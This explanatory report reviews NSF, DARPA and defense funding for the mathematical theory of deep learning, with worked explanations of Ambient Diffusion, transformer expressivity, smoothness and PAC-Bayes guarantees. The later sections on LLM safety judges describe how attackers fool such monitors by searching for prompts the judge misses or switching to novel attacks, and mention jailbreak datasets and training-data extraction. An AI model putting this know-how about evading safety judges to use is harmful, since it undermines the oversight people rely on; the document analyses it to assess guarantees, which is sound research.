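Researchers will combine these with projects in medical imaging, biology and automated theorem proving. The university emphasizes drug development and clinical diagnosis. The award also supports a large online master's program and activities for high-school students.

The fourth part addresses distribution shift, which the classical generalization bounds and the theorem on benign overfitting do not cover. NSF uses "safety" here when discussing models that fail on unfamiliar data. Alignment researchers worry about those failures, but also about models that handle unfamiliar data well while pursuing the wrong goal.

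The award record doesn't show how the money is divided among the four parts, so any figure for theory is a guess. The second part is explicitly labeled theory, and the others mix theorems with engineering. If applications, teaching and administration take half of the $4 million a year, $2 million remains. If half to three-quarters of that pays for work with a substantial theoretical element, theory receives between $1 million and $1.5 million a year.

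NSF says the institute's research on diffusion is "a key technology behind major Google products" and powers two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Neither generator comes from Google, and NSF doesn't name the papers it means, so it is hard to tell what the institute contributed.

### The physics institute at MIT

The MIT-led Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) also started in 2020. NSF renewed it for another five years and raised its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. That comes to almost $25 million over the five years.

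Much of the institute's work uses AI to do physics. Its members have built systems that sort collision data from the Large Hadron Collider in real time, models of how quarks and gluons interact, and tools that make a gravitational-wave detector more sensitive. Other members use physics to improve AI. For example, if rotating an object should not change a network's output, they can design the network to guarantee this instead of relying on it to learn the rule from data.

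By its renewal, the institute had published more than 300 papers and released more than 200 software packages, according to IAIFI. Eight postdoctoral fellows had finished its program, and three had become professors. In its next phase, the institute plans to do more research on what it calls the "physics of AI", which includes using physical reasoning to understand AI systems. This research overlaps with the aims of the Simons Foundation's physics collaboration.

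Three of IAIFI's four research areas are branches of physics. The fourth, foundational AI, includes a good deal of network design. If a tenth to a fifth of IAIFI's budget goes to explaining how networks learn, it spends $500,000 to $1 million a year on that work. By these rough estimates, each institute spends less on deep learning theory than a single NSF–Simons team could, though it has at least twice the budget.

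### Ambient Diffusion

Some of the Austin institute's work on diffusion combines a theorem with a practical use. Diffusion models normally learn from clean images to which researchers have added noise. In medicine and astronomy, clean images can be expensive or impossible to get. A fast MRI scan, for instance, records only some of the measurements needed for a complete picture.

In 2023 Giannis Daras, Kulin Shah and colleagues, including Klivans, presented Ambient Diffusion, a method for training a model on damaged images alone so that it learns what undamaged ones look like.

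The simplest kind of damage is missing pixels. A network trained on such images and scored only on the pixels that are present never learns to fill the gaps. It receives a noisy version of every pixel it will be scored on, and it is not penalized for bad guesses about the missing ones.

Daras and colleagues hide some additional pixels before the network receives the image. They then score its output on all the pixels they have, including the ones they have just hidden. Nothing in the input distinguishes the original gaps from the new ones, so the network can do well only by making a good guess at every gap. The loss is

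$$J(h)=\mathbb E\,\big\|A\big(h(\tilde A x_t,\tilde A)-x_0\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here $x_0$ is the complete image, $x_t$ is the same image with noise added, and $h$ is the network. $A$ keeps only the pixels available in the training image, and $\tilde A$ keeps the smaller set that the network receives. Because $A$ removes every pixel missing from the training image, the researchers can compute the loss without the complete image.

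To see why this works, take a single gap. Let $x$ be the pixel's true value, $h$ the network's guess, and $q$ the probability that the researchers have the pixel but have hidden it. If the damage has nothing to do with the image's content, the gap adds on average

$$q\,\mathbb E\big[(h-x)^2\big]$$

to the loss. The best guess is the average value of $x$ given everything the network receives. Changing $q$ makes the penalty larger or smaller but leaves the best guess the same, as long as $q$ is above zero. Without the extra hiding, $q$ would be zero and any guess would do.

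Daras and colleagues proved this for a broad class of damage. The network with the lowest loss outputs the average complete image given the noisy part it receives. Their main condition is, in effect, that every part of the image must have some chance of being present in the data but hidden from the network.

The amount of damage still matters in practice. Suppose half the pixels are missing and the researchers hide a tenth of the rest. The network then has gaps at 55% of the pixels, and the researchers know the right answer for one gap in 11. If 90% of the pixels are missing instead, they know it for only one gap in 91. The ideal answer is the same in both cases, but the network gets much less feedback in the second.

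In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces and animals, the method learned to generate complete images by training on incomplete ones. This worked even when every training image lacked 90% of its pixels, though the results got worse as more pixels were missing. Daras and colleagues retrained a large image model on a small set of damaged MRI scans and reported that it learned what clean scans look like without memorizing the training set. A network that has never received a complete training image has less opportunity to reproduce one, which also helps protect patients' privacy.

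The theorem covers the network's best guess from a partly hidden image, but a standard diffusion model generates pictures by guessing repeatedly from a whole noisy image. The researchers bridged this gap with an approximation, so the evidence for the quality of the final pictures is experimental. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about the damage, which fails if sicker patients move more and spoil more of their scans, because the pattern of missing data is then related to the patient's condition.

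### Three smaller calls

After choosing the two large NSF–Simons teams, NSF decided that many of the approaches in that competition better suited "smaller agile teams." In 2021 it issued a call for such teams without the Simons Foundation, *Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise* (SCALE MoDL). That December, *Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning and Related Areas* (MoDL+) encouraged theorists to apply to NSF's existing programs. In 2024, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (MFAI) again offered a separate budget.

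| Call | Budget | Size of each award | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE MoDL | $15 million in total | Up to $1.2 million over up to three years | Computer science, electrical engineering, and mathematics or statistics |
| MoDL+ | None of its own | Depends on the existing program | At least two of the above or the social sciences |
| MFAI | Up to $8.5 million a year for new awards | $500,000 to $1.5 million over three years | A mix that suits the project, from the same fields |

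NSF planned 15 to 20 awards under SCALE MoDL, averaging between $750,000 and $1 million each. One reason it gave for the program was that reliable training took so much data and computing that few organizations could afford it. NSF hoped that better theory would make the technology available to more people.

Columbia University's *Foundations of Deep Learning* lists $300,000 from NSF for Christos Papadimitriou and David Blei from December 2021 to November 2024. The grant was probably part of SCALE MoDL because the dates fit, although the listing doesn't name the program. The wider project set out to study what networks can represent, how much data they need, how gradient descent trains them, and how they behave under attack or when the data change. It also covered control and the connection between artificial networks and the brain.

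MoDL+ added interpretability, reproducibility and the measurement of uncertainty to the suggested topics. Because it directed applicants to other programs, the letter doesn't show how much money it brought to the field. NSF asked applicants to put "MoDL" in their proposal titles, which makes some of the resulting grants easier to find.

By 2024, NSF's questions were closer to those theorists were working on. The MFAI call mentions double descent, training dynamics and in-context learning, and covers foundation models. NSF also said, as it had not in its 2020 call, that it wanted mathematics to help society benefit from AI "while forestalling the unintended consequences of a disruptive technology." This is closer to a safety rationale, but NSF did not mention severe risks from advanced AI, and its main aims were scientific discovery and better AI systems. MFAI is therefore a mainstream program,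 unlike the safety research that NSF has funded separately with a philanthropy.

NSF expected to make up to 15 MFAI awards in each competition. Fifteen awards from $8.5 million would average about $567,000, close to the minimum, so larger grants mean fewer winners. Three awards show the range of subjects:

- UCLA (2026) announced a grant of $1 million, shared with Purdue University, to study how and why models memorize their training data. The team wants to find signs of memorization that engineers can compute cheaply while a model is still training.
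- The University of Washington received $600,000 for NSF's *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, and NSF lists another $200,000 for a collaborating team. They hope to explain why large models work so well and to make progress depend less on sheer scale. The abstract gives American leadership, prosperity and national security as reasons for the work.
- David Chiang at the University of Notre Dame received $760,000 for NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*, which runs from August 2025 to July 2028.

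NSF is also funding a project on how features emerge in two-layer networks, kernel methods and transformers. The project may lead to alternatives to current architectures or better ways of controlling them.

### Using logic to describe what a transformer can do

Chiang's project studies expressivity, or which tasks a network could perform with the best possible weights. If no weights would let a type of network perform a task, no amount of training will help. NSF's abstract says this matters most where users need safety guarantees, because a model may solve a task at a small scale but be certain to fail at a larger one.

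The project is modeled on a well-known correspondence between logic and programming languages, which lets researchers carry results from one field to the other. Chiang wants a similar correspondence between the parts of a neural network and the parts of a logic. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023), an earlier example of this kind of work, gives a logic that describes exactly which patterns one type of transformer can recognize.

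Yang and colleagues studied hard attention, where each position reads from only one other position, the one with the highest score. If several positions tie, it reads from the leftmost or the rightmost. Each position can read only from positions to its left, and the network receives no separate information about where each position is in the text. The last position gives a yes-or-no answer.

The matching logic is linear temporal logic, which describes events in a sequence. Its main operator here is "since". The formula "$\phi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position and $\phi$ is true at every position in between. "False since $a$" therefore means that the previous symbol is $a$, because "false" is never true, so there can be no positions in between.

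One task that this transformer can perform is to recognize strings that repeat $ab$, such as $ababab$. A string passes if it ends in $b$ and if each symbol is $b$ exactly when the one before it is $a$. In the logic, the second rule is

$$G=\big(b\leftrightarrow(\text{false since }a)\big),$$

and the whole test, applied at the last position, is

$$b\;\wedge\;G\;\wedge\;\neg(\text{true since }\neg G).$$

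The last part means that no earlier position breaks the rule. The string $abbab$ fails the test:

| Position | Symbol | Is the previous symbol $a$? | Does it follow rule $G$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | No | Yes |
| 2 | $b$ | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $b$ | No | No |
| 4 | $a$ | No | Yes |
| 5 | $b$ | Yes | Yes |

A transformer can carry out this test with two attention layers. The first reads the previous symbol, and the ordinary network layer after it checks the rule. The second searches leftward from the last position for a violation and finds one at position 3.

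The same kind of transformer cannot determine whether a string of $a$'s has even length. Every position starts with the same information. In the first layer, position 1 has nothing to its left, but every other position reads an $a$, so the positions from 2 onward still match one another. In the second layer, position 2 can read only from position 1, so it may become different. The positions from 3 onward all have the same information to choose from and select the same thing. Each further layer separates at most one more position from the rest. After ten layers, positions 11 and 12 still hold identical information, so the transformer must give the same answer for 11 $a$'s as for 12.

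A ten-layer model could therefore be right about every string of up to ten $a$'s and wrong about half of all longer ones. A developer who tested only short strings would find no errors.

Yang and colleagues proved that this type of transformer can recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are the patterns one can build from single letters by joining them, combining alternatives and taking all strings that do not fit a given pattern. Earlier work had mostly shown either that a transformer could do certain things or that it could not do others, without proving that these results together covered every case. Yang and colleagues also showed that adding layers always lets this type of transformer recognize more patterns.

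The problems a transformer can solve depend on its design. With a standard encoding of positions as waves, it can tell odd positions from even ones and solve the problem about strings of $a$'s. It still cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

Real transformers use soft attention, which blends information from many positions, so the result doesn't describe them directly. Yang and colleagues defend their simplified model partly by citing the parity task. Other researchers have designed soft-attention transformers that compute parity, but transformers have failed to learn it in practice, so the simplified model may be more realistic on this task. They also cite evidence that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions.

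For soft attention, the results are less complete. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes a logic with counting that lies between transformers with limited numerical precision and those with unlimited precision. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) gives another counting logic, in which every formula can be translated into a standard transformer. Standard transformers can therefore do any task this logic can express, but they may be able to do more.

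A statement about the best possible weights also doesn't show whether gradient descent will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a more recent survey, calls the link between these results and trained models a central challenge. An alignment researcher could use an impossibility result to rule out a capability in a particular architecture. A possibility result is less useful for predicting behavior, because the same architecture can also represent many things a developer doesn't want.

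The exact result came almost two years before the grant, so MFAI paid Chiang to continue research that was already producing results. The University of Notre Dame lists *Knee-deep in C-RASP*, a 2025 paper by Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and Chiang on how transformers' abilities depend on depth.

### Pressure on NSF's budget

NSF pays for an AI institute in installments, so a cut by Congress can reduce its funding partway through the project. Small grants can be safer. NSF has already committed all $760,000 of Chiang's award, but by September 2025 it had committed only $6.5 million of the $20 million announced for the Austin institute.

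For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget to $3.9 billion, about 57% less than the year before. The proposal protected AI research but made deep cuts to mathematics and most other fields. Deep learning theory depends on funding for both, since NSF's mathematics division helps sponsor the Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI) program. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion in January 2026.

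Existing grants were also at risk. In the spring of 2025 NSF began canceling grants that it said no longer fit its priorities, and that summer it suspended about 300 at UCLA during the federal government's dispute with the university. About two weeks later, a federal judge ordered NSF to restore them. UCLA is a partner in the Austin institute and shares the MFAI grant on memorization, so a longer suspension could have disrupted both.

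NSF's AI institutes program is not accepting proposals until it issues another call, according to a copy of NSF's notice in Granted AI's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. The last deadline in the current MFAI call is October 9, 2026.

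## DARPA's AI Quantified

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research that might be useful to the US military. In June 2024 it invited proposals for Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a program to work out mathematically what a generative AI model will and will not do. DARPA set the question, the tests and a numerical target, whereas NSF mostly let theorists choose their own questions.

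DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), treats AI as essential to the Defense Department's missions. DARPA complains that nobody has a method for guaranteeing what an AI system can do, or for knowing when and why an ability will fail to appear. The call does not mention AI escaping human control, so AIQ counts as a mainstream program. Still, DARPA asks more directly than NSF does for the guarantees about untested inputs that alignment researchers want.

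### Three levels of prediction

In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Patrick Shafto, the program's manager at its launch, compared current evaluations to quizzes for people. A model answers a list of questions and gets a score. But slightly rewording a question can completely change the answer, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do even on reworded versions of the same questions.

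Crude scoring can also mislead. Researchers had reported that new abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. In a 2023 paper that DARPA cites, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues attributed this apparent suddenness to the choice of score. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit improves from 80% to 95%, its share of perfect answers jumps from about 11% to about 60%, even though the underlying skill has improved much more gradually.

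DARPA hypothesizes that mathematics, with better measurement and modeling, will allow "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities". The program tests this at three levels.

| Level | What researchers must predict | Some of the mathematics DARPA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model's scores on particular test questions | Smoothness, information theory, scaling laws |
| Classes of problems | Its performance across a whole range of related problems | Combinatorics, topology, the inference of hidden skills |
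| Natural classes | Which model or architecture suits a given class of problems | Optimal transport, algebraic geometry |

For specific problems, an evaluator can hide some of a model's test results, have a theory team predict them from the rest, and then repeat this with other results hidden. DARPA wants the predictions to fall within 5% of the measured values. If a model scores 0.80 on the hidden questions, a prediction between 0.76 and 0.84 would meet the target.

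This test is less demanding than a guarantee, which has to hold for every question in its scope. A forecast can be right about the hidden questions and badly wrong about others. If the hidden questions come from the same collection as the rest, the test also provides little evidence about the forecast's accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers need predictions for classes of problems that they can build from parts. DARPA breaks a task down into language ability, type of problem and subject. A team that knows how well a model reads French and how well it does algebra might try to predict how well it does algebra in French.

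At the level of natural classes, researchers start with a task and look for the model best suited to it. One of DARPA's examples is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would be better at logical reasoning. Ideally, researchers could use a theory of what an architecture makes easy or hard to predict this before anyone trains the model. David Chiang's NSF project on transformers and logic has a similar aim, but covers only what an architecture could do at best.

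### A guarantee from smoothness

One of the methods DARPA suggests relies on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Let $f(x)$ be a model's score on prompt $x$, such as the probability it gives to the correct answer, and let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between two prompts. If $L$ is a constant for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

holds for every pair of prompts, then one test result also covers the prompts nearby. Take $L=0.1$ and a prompt on which the model scores 0.90. Within a distance of 0.5, the score can fall by at most $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, so it is at least 0.85 on every prompt in that neighborhood, including prompts that nobody has thought of.

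It is hard to find a useful $L$ for language models because that first requires a sensible distance between prompts. Adding the word "not" changes only a few letters but can reverse the right answer, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing.

Even with a good measure of distance, the constant $L$ may be too large to give a useful guarantee. Suppose two wordings of a question are 0.1 apart, and the model scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Then $L$ must be at least 10, so a perfect score on one prompt guarantees nothing about prompts at a distance of 0.1 or more. Shafto's point about rewordings implies that chatbots have many such pairs.

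A theorist could instead try to calculate $L$ from the weights, by finding an upper limit on how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplying the limits together. If each of 32 layers could double a change, the product would be about 4.3 billion. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a change amplified by one layer shrinks in the next, so the network's true constant might be far smaller.

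The number of tests required also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With $L=0.1$ and a score of 0.90 on every tested prompt, ten evenly spaced tests guarantee a score of at least 0.85 along a line of length 10. A square with sides of 10 takes 100 tests, if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, and a $k$-dimensional cube takes $10^k$. Large language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, so nobody could test their whole input space this way. For this approach to work, researchers would have to show that realistic prompts occupy a much smaller part of that space.

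DARPA cites only a personal communication from the statistician Carey Priebe for the method, so applicants had to work around these problems themselves.

### Separate teams for theory and testing

DARPA divided the work between theory teams and evaluation teams. No organization could be selected for both, so no team has the final say on whether its own theory works. Theory teams derive results about generalization and turn them into software. Evaluation teams define how that software must connect to their tests, then check its predictions on large models and collections of questions.

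The evaluators test each method on Llama and at least one other open model, such as Phi-2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also "close" these models by fine-tuning them. DARPA doesn't explain the procedure in detail, but the extra training changes the weights, so theorists who have studied the public version haven't studied the exact model being tested. This makes the test more realistic, because AI companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models private.

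The program has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. Researchers work first on specific problems and classes of problems, then on architectures and combinations of classes. DARPA planned monthly calls with each lead researcher, site visits and regular meetings of all the teams, whereas NSF mainly asks its grant holders for an annual report.

DARPA offered contracts, cooperative agreements and more flexible deals called "other transactions", but no grants. It judged proposals first on scientific merit, then on their value to its mission "to create or prevent technological surprise", and finally on whether their costs were realistic. DARPA expected the work to be unclassified, anticipated no limits on publishing fundamental research, and encouraged teams to release their software under open-source licenses.

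### Awards and progress so far

The software company Kitware won a $3.7 million contract for evaluation. *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes Kitware's system, MAGNET, which will check the theory teams' predictions on text, images and combinations of the two. Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems from outside the usual subjects, which would test the theories harder than withholding part of a familiar dataset. Each test will come with an "evaluation card" that records exactly what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions.

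DARPA can probably stop the contract after the first phase if the work disappoints. HigherGov's record of the contract, *HR001125CE017* (2025), lists a maximum value of $3,715,656 but a current value of about $2 million, of which DARPA had committed $893,000 by May 2025. The current period runs from May 9, 2025 to November 9, 2026, exactly the length of one phase, and the contract could continue until May 2028.

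The research institute SRI International received $1,768,725, according to a copy of the award notice in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The notice does not describe SRI's task.

Two other DARPA awards fit the program, although their announcements don't name it. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project by Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang at Maryland and Andrew Wilson at New York University. They want language models to give stable answers when users reword a question, handle unfamiliar tasks, and resist manipulation. Their plan includes smoothing, which averages out small variations. Wilson has argued that long-known generalization bounds already explain much of deep learning.

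The other award is larger. University of Michigan's *$3 million DARPA funding for research on emergent capabilities in language models* (2025) announces a project on how language models combine skills, led by Wei Hu with collaborators at Princeton and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The topic is close to AIQ's second level, and DARPA's call cites a theory of complex skills by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal as a promising start.

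The Kitware and SRI awards total about $5.5 million, and all four awards total about $10.3 million, roughly as much as one NSF–Simons team received over five years. The true total is probably higher, since Kitware mentions "a large number of performer teams". Neither the call nor the program's web page, DARPA's *AIQ*, gives an overall budget.

That page lists no results either, and Kitware's December 2025 update reports a workshop paper but no test of a theory team's predictions. If the other teams started when Kitware did, the first phase has not quite ended, so it is too early to treat the lack of published results as a failure.

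### Why compression tightens a guarantee

A smoothness guarantee covers individual prompts. Theorists have made more progress on guarantees about a model's average error over a population of prompts, using a method called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

If someone fixes a single model before collecting any data, its error on $n$ random examples may by luck be lower than its true error. The chance that this gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

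Training complicates this, because an engineer chooses the model after looking at the data and may pick one that was merely lucky. But if a file of $b$ bits is enough to specify the chosen model, the engineer had at most $2^b$ models to choose from. The chance that even one of them looks better than it is by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^b e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

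$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a special case of the bound Wilson uses, with equal weight on every file of the same length. Removing one bit from the file halves the number of models that might have looked good by luck. The table gives the square-root penalty term for $\delta=0.05$.

| Length of the file | Penalty with 792 examples | Penalty with 300,567 examples |
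|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2,600 bits | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 million bits | 29.6 | 1.52 |

A penalty of more than 1 makes the bound vacuous. The random-label experiment helps explain the pattern. A model needs about 792 bits to memorize 792 random yes-or-no labels. An 80-bit file can't hold them, so if the model does well on the examples, it must have found something that applies more widely. A file of two million bits could hold all the labels in either column.

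PAC-Bayes extends this reasoning. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads weight over the possible models (the prior, $P$). After training, the analyst does so again (the posterior, $Q$), and the penalty depends on how far the weight has moved. The measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one trained model $h$, this reduces to $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in Wilson's bound. With a prior $P$ that favors short files, this value is smaller for models that can be compressed more.

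### From predicting words to judging answers

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to get non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Language models were harder because they are much larger. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. They made the models compressible by combining low-rank adaptation, the low-compute retraining method that Bin Yu studied, with training in a small random subspace of the weights. A second paper that year treated individual tokens as data points, which increased $n$, and covered larger models.

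Those bounds were about how well a model predicts the next token, and a model that does this well can still give false or harmful answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applied the method to judges, which in this paper are language models that read a user's prompt and another model's response and label the exchange safe or unsafe. Companies use such judges to decide whether to block a response, and some alignment researchers hope to use them to oversee systems that people can't check themselves.

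Lamb and colleagues adapted each of five existing judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four collections of labelled exchanges. The bound includes a penalty for the adaptation but not for the size of the original judge, because engineers had fixed that judge beforehand.

With ordinary low-rank adaptation, the file still took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest collection, so the researchers used a much more restricted method, with as little as one adjustable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, they could round each number to −1, 0 or 1 and store it in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. An earlier version of the method also stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, which added 512 bits. Their version, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for all layers, which shrinks the main contents of the file from 576 bits to 80.

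These results are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge. Errors are the share of exchanges it labelled wrongly, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Collection | Labelled examples | Ordinary adaptation: test error | Ordinary adaptation: bound | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 100% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
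| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 100% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

On BeaverTails, the bound is less than one percentage point above the measured error, which is tight for a field whose bounds were mostly vacuous a decade ago. On Egida, the bound is more than twice the measured error but still below the 50% error rate of a coin flip.

In every row, the more accurate judge has no useful guarantee. The worst case is the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Aegis. Its LoRA-GT version has a bound of 32.2% and a test error of 28.2%, but ordinary adaptation would reduce the error to 11.8%. Choosing the version with the better guarantee would therefore more than double the mistakes.

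Too much compression can worsen the bounds. Using 2 bits per number gave the best bounds on average for the two small collections, but 4 bits did better for the two large ones, because the penalty was already small and coarser rounding only made the judges less accurate.

DARPA does not appear in the paper's acknowledgements. Lamb and colleagues thank a research grants program at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Canadian and Ontario governments, the sponsors of Toronto's Vector Institute, and the British research funder UKRI. Tim Rudner, one of Lamb's coauthors, also co-wrote the first 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues. The work supports AIQ's hypothesis that mathematics can yield useful guarantees, but nothing in the paper indicates that AIQ funded it. Wilson had also worked on compression bounds for years before the program made its first awards.

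### Whether a held-out test would do as well

An operator can get a guarantee without any theory of compression by setting aside some labelled examples, keeping them out of training, and testing the finished judge on them. Since the judge is fixed before this test, $b$ drops out of the formula. With $m$ held-out examples,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{held-out error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

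A judge that is wrong on 10% of 200 held-out examples has a true error below about 19%, with 95% confidence. This bound is much better than the 36% bound on Egida, and the operator could use the more accurate form of adaptation.

Lamb and colleagues give two reasons for using their method instead of a held-out test. Safety labels can be scarce, and any used for testing can't be used for training. A held-out test also doesn't show why a judge generalizes, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound shows how the complexity of the adaptation matters.

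The second reason is the better one. An operator who can spare 200 labels will usually get a stronger guarantee by using them as a held-out test set. But because 80 bits can adapt a capable judge to a new set of rules, a theorist can conclude that the pretrained model must already contain most of what it needs, which a held-out score alone would not show.

The compression bound therefore covers only the small adaptation, not how the original judge acquired its abilities. The guarantee also requires that the original judge did not depend on the labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues used standard public collections and say they are not aware that any were in the judges' training data. If some were, the bound would no longer be valid as a proof.

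### Deliberate and novel misuse

Both kinds of bound make the usual assumption that future prompts come from the same source as the labelled examples. Someone who wants to misuse a model has an incentive to break this assumption by searching for prompts on which the judge fails and sending only those.

Suppose a trick always fools the judge but appears in only one of every thousand exchanges in the labelled data. It adds just 0.1 percentage points to the average error, so it hardly affects the bound, but an attacker who always uses it will fool the judge every time.

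If the new source makes no exchange more than $c$ times as likely as before, the average error can grow by at most a factor of $c$. The bound of 16.9% on BeaverTails would become 33.8% for $c=2$ and would be vacuous for $c=6$. In the example with the trick, $c$ is 1,000. If the new source contains an attack that never appeared in the original, no finite $c$ is large enough.

One of DARPA's examples in the AIQ call is a deliberate attack, in which people construct simple prompts that make a model output up to thousands of characters of its training data. DARPA adds that larger models seem to leak more. An average over ordinary prompts would not show how a model behaves under such an attack.

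Lamb and colleagues reply that the source can include attacks. Egida consists of attempts to get past a model's safety training, and their bounds for it are non-vacuous, which fairly answers the claim that such bounds only cover polite users. But people already knew about the attacks in Egida, and the bounds are weakest there. An attacker who learns how the judge works can switch to a different attack.

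They also point out that an operator can repeat the calculation when conditions change. For an adaptation that is already trained, this takes one pass over new labelled examples. The operator must also repeat it after an update to the monitored model, its instructions or the way it generates text, since each of these changes the source. Repeating the calculation works well for gradual changes, but the operator has to notice a new attack and collect labelled examples of it first, and the harm may occur before then.

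The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), DARPA's partner in AIQ, takes a similar view of AI security in general. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is based on the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. If the extension to AI security holds, operators will have to keep checking their systems after release, even if they had guarantees at the start.

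A smoothness guarantee covers every prompt within a certain distance, whoever wrote it, so an attacker has to make a change larger than that distance. This can be hard with images, because a large change may be visible. But with text, an attacker can completely reword a request and keep its meaning, so a guarantee that covers only small changes stops few determined people.

Another approach is to give up guarantees and try to predict individual failures. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but they are unpredictable. The first system is safer despite making more mistakes, because a human can take over after dark.

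Their benchmark applies this idea to language models. A second program, the assessor, estimates from the prompt alone whether the model will answer correctly, and the operator rejects prompts that look too risky. The score is the share of prompts the operator can accept while keeping errors below a limit such as 5%. The data include results for 41 models or model versions on 11,383 questions. For 38 of them, the data also include results on another 5,761 questions of a different kind, which test whether the assessor still works on unfamiliar material.

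Pacchiardi and colleagues mention AIQ alongside proposals for AI with safety guarantees, and suggest that their benchmark could test such methods. They acknowledge that attackers could also use an assessor to find prompts that cause harm, though they expect defenders to benefit more. Like any trained model, the assessor can be wrong about attacks unlike anything in its training data.

DARPA is also trying to build systems for which stronger proofs are possible. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a newer program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions by explicit logical steps. A logical proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, however unusual, but somebody has to express the requirement in logic first. That is feasible for a rule such as "never exceed this speed", but nobody knows how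 to do it for "never help with a harmful request".

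## Defense funding for robustness, and the AI Forge program

Armed forces had a reason to fund neural network theory before chatbots existed, because an enemy may tamper with a network's inputs. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* describes how simple tricks can make a targeting system mistake an enemy vehicle for a friendly one, or the reverse. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program dealt only with such attacks, while its newer AI Quantified program deals with models' abilities in general.

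### GARD

When it launched the program, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car whose network mistook a stop sign, altered in ways a person would hardly notice, for a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA called such attacks an "acute safety challenge", by which it meant accidents caused by an attacker, not AI escaping human control.

According to DARPA's *GARD*, attackers needed to know less and less about a system to fool it, and their attacks were getting better at beating new defenses. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reports DARPA's view that researchers had made limited progress on defenses partly because they had no comprehensive theory of why networks are vulnerable.

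GARD had three aims, which MeriTalk lists as theoretical foundations, defenses based on them, and a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, allowed grants as well as contracts, unlike the later AI Quantified. One team, led by Intel and Georgia Tech, announced a four-year project in 2020 and described its value only as "multimillion-dollar".

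In December 2021, DARPA (2021) publicly released a testbed, datasets and software tools from the program, which served the third aim. They let researchers compare defenses under the same attacks, but a defense that withstands every attack in a testbed may still fail against a new one.

### University teams under MURI

The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force also pay for basic science through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which began in 1985. An award averages about $7.5 million over five years, three-quarters of what each NSF–Simons team received. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that 20 teams won funding for fiscal year 2026, out of 451 preliminary proposals.

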